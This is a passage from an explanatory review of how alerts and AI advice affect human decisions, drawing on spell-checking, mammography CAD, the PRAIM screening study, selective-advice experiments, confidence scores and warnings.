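Thirty-five participants said which setting they preferred, and they were not significantly more likely to choose the one where they had made fewer errors (p = 0.23). Better spellers and people whose results differed greatly between the settings were no better at choosing. But participants only stated a preference afterwards, with no feedback on how well they had done.

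Gadala and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similar problems. Botzer and colleagues reported in 2010 that people generally moved a threshold in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In a 1998 study by Lehto and colleagues, people moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. Lawrence and colleagues found in 2002 that users were more satisfied but made less accurate decisions when they could choose a tool's settings.

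Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, point out that users need both the relevant information and the ability to adjust a threshold correctly. Proofreaders rarely have that information because they seldom learn which accepted flags were false or which misspellings both they and the checker missed.

Some tools come with adjustable thresholds but no guidance on setting them. Gadala and colleagues recommend that suppliers and employers test each tool with its intended users on typical tasks, then base their guidance on the results. This testing would be expensive, and a major software update could make the guidance obsolete.

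### Tuning a tool to its users' errors

A designer can also set different thresholds for different kinds of item. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues propose making a tool more sensitive to the kinds of case its users tend to get wrong. They call this tuning for "diversity", because the tool and the user should fail on different cases. The tool could then be less sensitive to cases that users rarely miss, which would reduce false prompts on those cases.

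Suppose readers miss 5% of one kind of cancer and 40% of another. If a tool marked 10 more cancers of the first kind, readers would have missed only about 0.5 of them on their own. With 10 more of the second kind, they would have missed about 4. The same improvement in the tool would therefore offer eight times the benefit for the second kind, provided the extra cancers it marked were as likely to be missed by readers as others of the same kind.

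The main objection is that the tool may be least reliable on these items. In the British trial, CAD tended to miss the same cancers that the readers missed. Alberdi and colleagues report a further analysis of that trial, in which CAD made relatively easy cancers easier to detect and relatively difficult ones harder.

Lowering the threshold for a difficult kind of item does not make the tool better at distinguishing targets from non-targets. If flagging each extra difficult cancer produced ten times as many false prompts as flagging each extra easy one, and readers accepted the same share of false prompts for both, the eightfold advantage would disappear. If readers were also more willing to accept false prompts on difficult cases, lowering the threshold could do more harm than good.

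Lowering the threshold for flagging an item is more promising when items are hard for people but not for software. A spell-checker with a large dictionary recognises "bourgeois" as easily as "table", so its designer can make it sensitive to misspelled rare words without adding many false flags. If the items are also hard for the software, designers would need a better algorithm or a new source of information before lowering the threshold made sense.

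### Staying silent on doubtful items

A tool that is unreliable on some items might be more helpful if it gave no advice on them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses when this is best for a person who treats the AI's information as independent of their own, even though the two partly overlap. If the overlap is small, the person always benefits from the AI. If it is moderate and the AI is weak, the person loses more by counting the shared evidence twice than they gain from the new information, so the AI should withhold its advice.

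An experiment with wildlife photographs gives some support to withholding advice. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether an animal was present in photographs that an AI had been too uncertain to classify. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message, and 61.9% of the time when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not given a prediction.

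Showing the AI's prediction made people less accurate on average. Compared with no message, a prediction shown alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Correct predictions left less room for improvement because people were already right on about 66% of the photographs the AI classified correctly, compared with about half of those it got wrong.

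The researchers chose photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. The AI was right on about 58% of all the photographs it deferred on. At that rate, showing its predictions would have lowered accuracy by only about 0.7 points, too small a difference to rule out a benefit.

Predictions also had more influence when people were less confident. Seeing a prediction raised agreement with the AI by 11.6 points for low-confidence judgements and 4.5 points for high-confidence ones. These figures don't measure how often people accepted false alerts, because they also include correct predictions and wrong "no animal" predictions, which are misses.

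Not flagging an item has two drawbacks. Users who are unsure about the item get no help, and people benefited greatly from advice on the noisier of the two tasks discussed below. Users may also take the absence of an alert to mean that the item is safe.

Alberdi and colleagues describe a test of this second effect, using mammograms that included many cancers the tool had missed. One group of readers saw the tool's output and a comparable group did not. When the tool had placed no prompts on a cancer case, readers who saw its output recalled the woman 33% of the time, compared with 54% for readers who did not.

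This changes the calculation for the 100 alerts. Suppose the user takes silence as reassurance and acts on 8 of the 20 unmarked targets instead of 12, and on 4 of the 80 unmarked non-targets instead of 8. Compared with silence, the alerts add 8 caught targets and 28 false acceptances. They become worthwhile once a miss does 3.5 times as much harm as a false action, rather than 6 times as much, as calculated earlier. A designer who compared alerts with having no tool would therefore set the threshold too high.

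An "undecided" message might avoid this false reassurance. At a cost ratio of 5, it would be better than either an alert or silence if the user went back to acting on 12 targets and 8 non-targets. The wildlife experiment suggests that people can use such a message, although its participants had to judge every photograph. In a long text or a mammogram, marking an item "undecided" would also draw attention to it, and so might have some of the same effects as an alert.

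### Learning when to advise

The value rule requires an estimate of how users will respond to each alert, and software can learn this from experiments. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, trained a system on decisions that people had made about the same items with and without advice. For each new item, the system estimates:

value of showing advice = chance of a user error without it − chance of a user error with it

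It shows advice only when this value is positive. If the amount of advice is limited, it starts with the items where the value is highest. This is the earlier value rule for a single item, with misses and false actions weighted equally.

The first test of the system used stored decisions. When people judged whether emails were fraudulent, they were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always had it. Showing advice only on the roughly 30% of emails where the system predicted the most benefit raised this to about 81%. The test set had only about 200 emails, so this is modest evidence that selective advice is better than none. In the other task, naming objects in noisy images, constant advice raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and the system reached about 86% by withholding very little of the advice.

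On the emails, a simpler policy of showing advice on the most uncertain items never beat giving no advice. Giacchetta and colleagues explain that uncertainty measures how hard an item is, not how much advice would help. For this reason, a rule to flag doubtful items can fail, as can a rule to stay silent on them.

Two live studies followed, with 545 people in total. On the images, people were right 80% of the time when the system chose when to show advice and 77% when they chose for themselves. On the emails, the difference was not significant (82% and 83%). Neither study included a group that always received advice or one that never did, so the studies don't show whether selective advice beat those alternatives in live use.

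In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) compared selective advice with constant advice and no advice. They asked 1,096 people to estimate the chance that criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. In the selective condition, a learned policy showed an algorithm's estimate after the person's first estimate only if the algorithm's was likely to be more accurate, which happened in 37% of cases. The average error was 38 percentage points with this policy, 42 with constant advice and 44 with none.

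But the choice between selective and constant advice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Noti and Chen also counted any estimate above 30% as a prediction that the defendant would break the terms.

| | Wrongly judged high-risk, among those who kept the terms | Wrongly judged low-risk, among those who broke them |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Constant advice | 38.0% | 41.8% |
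| Selective advice | 22.9% | 51.4% |

About a third of the defendants broke the terms, so for every 1,000 defendants, selective advice led to about 102 fewer false alarms than constant advice but 31 more misses. By this measure, selective advice was better only if a miss was less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

Another approach is to predict whether the user will accept the advice. The system in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) advises only when it estimates at least a 50% chance of acceptance, and its training accounts for the effort of resolving disagreements. This avoids pointless interruptions. But because people are easier to persuade when they are unsure, the system would probably concentrate its advice on items they were already unsure about, where its accuracy would matter most.

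Giving advice less often can also make people more willing to accept it, which Noti and Chen call the "scarcity effect". People who received the algorithm's estimate on a random selection of cases adopted it unchanged 68% of the time when it differed from their own, compared with 31% for people who received it on every case. Within the first group, those who happened to receive advice less often followed it more.

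The effect may depend on how expert people think they are. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions. One group received AI advice on all eight, and the other on all but two, chosen at random. The researchers told the second group that the AI gave advice when it judged that its input would help. They compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

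| Self-rated expertise | Accepted after constant advice | Accepted after selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between the two groups, although the fall among less confident people could have been due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among self-rated experts to the reduced effort of evaluating advice, but by their own estimate this accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points.

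The AI's advice in this experiment was always sound, so self-rated experts did no harm by accepting more of it. With a fallible alerting tool, greater acceptance could offset some of the benefit of raising fewer alerts. Suppose a tool stops flagging most doubtful items and its false alerts fall from 50 to 20. If users then accept 40% of the false alerts instead of 20%, they accept 8, only two fewer than before.

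## Presenting an alert on a doubtful item

A designer who has decided that a tool should flag an item still has to choose when the flag appears and what it looks like. These choices matter because a false alert can draw the user's attention to an item, settle a doubt about it, or both, and different displays interrupt different steps. A designer could delay the red line under "preventive" until the writer has judged the word, or show it only on request. Adding a confidence score, a warning or a reason might instead change how much weight the writer gives the alert.

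### Searching before the alert appears

Showing a prompt only after the reader has formed an opinion should protect the reader's own judgement. Researchers at the University of Warwick tested this on students, using the same kind of mammogram search as Kunar's earlier experiments with novices. One image in ten had a cancer. Red boxes correctly marked 60% of the cancers but also appeared on a quarter of the normal images, so about a fifth of the boxes surrounded a cancer.

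Two groups of 20 students each tried two arrangements.

| Group | When the box appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | With the image | 26% | 30% |
| First | On request, after a first answer | 32% | 17% |
| Second | With the image | 29% | No significant difference |
| Second | Always, after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

Searching the image before seeing any prompts helped the students miss fewer cancers, but it did not help them reject false boxes. On normal images with a box, they raised false alarms about as often whether the box appeared immediately or later. This work therefore only partly supports Patterson and Kunar (2024), who cite it in *The message matters* as evidence that readers do best when they search first.

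The gain came from images that had a cancer in one place and a box in another. When the box was in the right place, searching first increased the share of cancers the students missed from 6% to 11%. They may have found it easier to dismiss a box after committing to an answer.

Part of the gain may also be an artefact. The students reported whether an image had a cancer but not where it was, so a student who overlooked the cancer and then accepted the misplaced box got credit for finding it. They gave their second answer in only about half a second, which leaves little time for another search. But if they had simply become more willing to believe a late box, they should also have raised more false alarms on normal images, and they did not. Some of them had probably found the cancer before a misplaced box could distract them.

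### Alerts on request

An alert that appears only on request can't sway a user who doesn't ask for it. In the first Warwick group, students asked for the box on only 34% of images. They raised far fewer false alarms but missed more cancers. If the averages in the table applied to all 1,000 images, showing boxes on request would have led to about 117 fewer false alarms and 6 more missed cancers. That would be better overall unless a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which it could well be in cancer screening.

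Students accepted false boxes more often when they had asked for help than when boxes appeared automatically. This fits the idea that people ask for help mainly when they are unsure. But the students gave no confidence ratings, and they may have asked about images they already suspected. The researchers also discarded about 14% of responses in this experiment as too fast to be real judgements.

Interactive CAD applies the same idea to individual spots. The reader clicks on a suspicious area, and the software shows its finding for that area, if it has one, and keeps its other findings hidden. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* reports a test with four screening radiologists and five other people with some skill in reading mammograms. They read 120 cases, including 40 with a cancer that the original screening had missed.

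At cutoffs that kept false recalls below 10%, the readers found an average of 34.8% of the cancers with interactive CAD and 25.1% without it. Most of the benefit went to the non-radiologists, who improved from about 25% to 39%. The radiologists went from 25% to 29%, and one of them did worse. Because the measure fixes the range of false recalls in advance, it can't show whether interactive CAD would make a radiologist recall more healthy women.

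The software could show 41 correct marks and 546 false ones. On average, readers called up about 33 of the correct marks and 272 of the false ones, so half of the false marks never appeared. Correct marks made up 7% of those available but 11% of those that readers saw. About eight correct marks also stayed hidden, although readers reported the cancer anyway in about three of those places.

Showing marks only on request therefore stops false alerts from drawing attention to areas the reader would have passed over. It does much less to stop false alerts from swaying a reader who is already unsure, because readers usually click on spots that already look suspicious.

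A false prompt can strongly influence someone who has asked for it. In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) had people with no medical training search artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits. In the first of two experiments, participants could click on a spot to call up any prompt there. They marked 93% of the spots where a true prompt appeared, 71% where a false one appeared, and only about 1% where none appeared.

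Accepting 71% of false prompts was probably reasonable, because the participants' own judgement had already filtered out most of them. A typical participant called up about 15 of the 36 true prompts and only 10 of the 200 false ones, so about 60% of the prompts they saw were true. They also made no more false positive errors overall than they did without CAD (0.22 per image compared with 0.26, not a significant difference). A likely reason is that seeing no prompt kept them from making other mistakes. They did not find more of the targets either, so the tool changed which errors they made without reducing the total.

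### Alerts after a radiologist has called an exam normal

The largest study of an alert that follows a judgement is PRAIM, which covered more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists in the German breast screening programme. It is reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists who used the AI software read each exam before seeing any marks. If they called it normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert called the "safety net" showed them the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

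| Stage | Number of exams |
|---|---|
| Read with AI support by at least one radiologist | 260,739 |
| Safety net alert shown | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. The exact share of false alerts they accepted depends on how many of the women whose alerts they rejected had cancer, which nobody knows yet. The share was about 43% if none did, and slightly higher if some did, because there would then have been fewer false alerts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out with two to three years of follow-up.

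An acceptance rate of about 43% is high for experienced readers who had just called the same exams normal. But accepting an alert only sent the exam to a conference of at least three radiologists, and about half of the accepted alerts did not lead to a recall. The alerts led to the recall of 337 women in whom no cancer was found, or about 1.7 for every cancer found. Among all recalls in the AI group, the ratio was nearly six to one.

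The alerts were also worth taking seriously. At least 9% of those shown were on exams of women with cancer, who accounted for 0.6% of all exams. The share was higher among alerts because the software used a strict threshold, which triggered the safety net on only 1.5% of exams. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on exams with a safety net alert and 30 seconds on exams that the software had not classified, so they seem to have looked again, unlike the Warwick students.

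Eisemann and colleagues argue that showing the alert after the first reading limits automation bias. The study doesn't test this, since no radiologists saw the same alerts at the start. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI than without it (37.4 women per 1,000 compared with 38.3, not a significant difference), but the software labelled more than half of all exams "normal", which may have reduced recalls enough to hide any that the alerts added. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI, and the comparison relies on a statistical correction for those choices.

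With this kind of design, people may search less carefully if they know that an alert will catch their mistakes. In a 2019 eye-tracking study, Du-Crow and colleagues found some evidence of this: people covered less of an image in their first search if prompts were going to follow. The extra cancers found in PRAIM, and the lower miss rate among the Warwick students who searched first, suggest that the benefit outweighed any such loss.

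Someone other than the original reader can also judge the alert. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a screening service in which two people read each mammogram before an AI system could flag it for arbitration. This process found additional cancers. An arbiter has no earlier decision to defend, but also hasn't formed an independent opinion before seeing that the exam was flagged.

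### Showing the tool's confidence

A confidence score should help the user give each alert the weight it deserves, provided the score is accurate.

In both experiments by Du-Crow and colleagues, each prompt came with a score from 1 to 100, and participants were more likely to act on prompts with higher scores. The effect was stronger for true prompts than for false ones, which might suggest that a score helps people tell them apart.

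How the researchers chose the scores makes that doubtful. A true prompt's score was the share of people who had found that target without help in an earlier study, so true prompts with high scores were on targets that were easy to see. Participants could have accepted them because they saw the target. The researchers gave false prompts random scores from the same range. A high score was therefore no evidence that a prompt was true, yet it still made people more likely to accept a false one.

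In the second experiment, some images also came with an overall score for how likely they were to contain a target. When the score was high, participants made more false positive errors on spots with no prompt than they did on the same images without the score. A general warning about an image can thus make people mistake harmless spots for targets, even when the tool hasn't marked those spots.

Real confidence scores are usually informative but often too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people online to say which of three American cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

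| Average stated confidence | Misuse of wrong advice | Disuse of right advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

Overstating confidence by ten points raised misuse from 28% to 41%, and only 26% of that group noticed the scores were too high. These rates are better for comparing groups than for estimating how often people accept errors. They don't appear to be simple shares of wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected. Participants shown accurate scores adopted 57% of the AI's advice overall, which would be impossible if they had accepted only about 28% of each kind.

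In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told new participants whether the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and misuse fell from 41% to 32%. But disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy was no larger than before. Participants trusted both the AI's scores and its answers less, although the answers were just as accurate as before.

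More practice might help people separate the two. In an experiment reported in *Learning to Trust* (2026), people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the AI was right, and then found out the truth. Over many trials they learned to correct for confidence scores that were too high or too low, and even for scores where high confidence meant low accuracy.

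That is encouraging for tools whose users quickly find out whether an alert was right. Proofreaders and radiologists seldom do, especially on doubtful items. A score that is accurate on average can be too high on those items, as can a tool's overall likelihood ratio. None of these experiments tested whether this happens. Designers would be safer checking the scores separately on items that users find hard than expecting users to discover the problem.

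Low scores can make false alerts less persuasive, as may have happened in the Nottingham study. But users are also likely to dismiss a real target if its score is low.

### Warnings and wording

A warning that a tool makes mistakes should reduce the weight users give to all its alerts. The Warwick researchers tried such a warning in three further experiments with about 40 students each. Half the students read a message about the benefits of the red boxes, and half read one about their drawbacks.

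A mild warning that the boxes were likely to cause missed cancers if used incorrectly made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, the researchers told one group that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored, and the other to use them. The warned group raised fewer false alarms on images with false boxes. They also missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, and no more when it was in the right place. In the third experiment, where cancers were rarer, the strong warning again reduced false alarms but had no significant effect on misses.

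The comparison may overstate the benefit of telling students to ignore the boxes. No group received a neutral message, so some of the difference may have come from the other students accepting more false boxes because the researchers had told them to use the boxes. The instruction to ignore the boxes did not appear to increase misses, but with about 20 students in each group, the experiments could have failed to detect a modest increase. Even the students who received that instruction did not fully ignore the boxes.

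The warning was also less fair when cancers were common. When half of the images had a cancer, 57% of the boxes surrounded one, so telling people to ignore the boxes was bad advice. The share fell to 20% when one image in ten had a cancer. Telling users how often an alert is right in their own setting would be more accurate than always telling them to ignore it, but the evidence that people neglect prevalence suggests they may not use the figure well.

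Patterson and Kunar varied the wording of the alert. They replaced the red box with a message beside the mammogram that read either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". Some of their 152 students saw a message only when the tool flagged a cancer. Others saw one on every image, and it read "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the tool flagged nothing.

Students raised more false alarms when a message wrongly indicated a cancer, and the softer wording, "likely" instead of "present", did not significantly reduce this effect. Only 20 of the 110 messages that indicated a cancer were correct, so both wordings greatly overstated the risk. The experiment didn't test a message such as "about one in five of these alerts is correct", which might have worked differently.

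Students missed the fewest cancers when the message read "Cancer Present" and appeared only on suspicious images. They missed more when every image carried a message, perhaps because explicit statements that there was no cancer reassured them. But the four versions ran as separate experiments, and one result is hard to explain. Students who saw "Cancer Likely" missed more of the cancers marked with that message than of the unmarked ones. The experiments need repeating before anyone relies on the ranking of the four versions.

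A message beside the image doesn't point to any particular spot, so the effect of a false alert can't depend entirely on a bright box drawing the eye to a harmless patch. The message could have caused false alarms by leading students to search longer and find something suspicious themselves, or by making them more likely to judge a patch they had already seen as suspicious.

### Reasons and alternatives

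An explanation could help a user judge an alert by giving them something to check. If a spell-checker flagged "preventive" and added that the usual spelling is "preventative", the writer could disprove that claim with a dictionary. But a fluent explanation can also make a false alert more convincing.

In the visual puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the 27 students saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, which was either written or a map of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI. The explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. Cohen and colleagues then compared several displays with 100 new participants, using puzzles on which they had fixed the AI's accuracy at 60%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a written explanation answered correctly 16% of the time, compared with 38% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option.

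The differences among the displays narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw answers from different AI systems, and the puzzles that one system got wrong may have been harder. People working alone solved only about 25% of all the puzzles, so many of those who failed to correct the AI would have been wrong anyway.

Written explanations did much better on logic questions from the American law school admission test. The same AI model supplied the answers for all four groups of 20 people.

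| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Reached the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation written by AI | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI's explanations helped people accept right answers and overcome wrong ones, so they did not work by making people more or less trusting in general. A likely reason is that a reader can check an argument against the text of a logic question and see where it fails, which is harder to do with a paragraph about the pattern in a picture. If so, explanations should be more useful for flags in text and code than for marks on medical images. Even with the best display, though, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

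Other explanations had no measurable effect on people's confidence in their decisions or their self-reported reliance on the AI in an experiment with about 200 people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the experiment, in which participants saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or neither. High stated certainty from the AI raised their confidence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Self-reported reliance is a weak guide to whether people accept errors, since someone who has accepted a convincing mistake may not know it.

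A tool could also show its two best answers, so that users can see what it is unsure about and choose for themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. Seeing both answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the AI had got right, but gave no significant benefit on the 76 it had got wrong. The paper interprets this difference as overreliance. That seems too strong, because people were no less accurate on those 76 questions than they had been without help. The display seems to have helped on some doubtful items without doing much harm on the others, which is a good result.

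### Displays and the user's prior doubt

Apart from the radiologists in PRAIM and the small interactive CAD study, most of these participants were students or members of the public. They had less skill than professionals and less reason to care about missing an artificial cancer pasted into an image. Professionals may respond less to a red box or a warning, though radiologists still accepted nearly half of the safety net alerts.

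Almost none of the tests looked separately at items users had been unsure about. Cohen and colleagues did so in their first puzzle experiment, where students who were less confident beforehand adopted the AI's answer more often. This pattern was about equally strong with written explanations and with maps, so neither display seems to have particularly reduced adoption among unsure students. However, with only 27 students, the experiment could have been too small to detect a real difference.

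The German software would allow a better test because it already records a radiologist's judgement before any alert appears. If radiologists also rated how sure they were that an exam was normal, researchers could compare how often they accepted false alerts when they were sure and when they were unsure. Showing the safety net's confidence score to a random half of the radiologists would then test whether the score helps when they are unsure. The rating would take a few seconds per exam, and a sample of exams would be enough.
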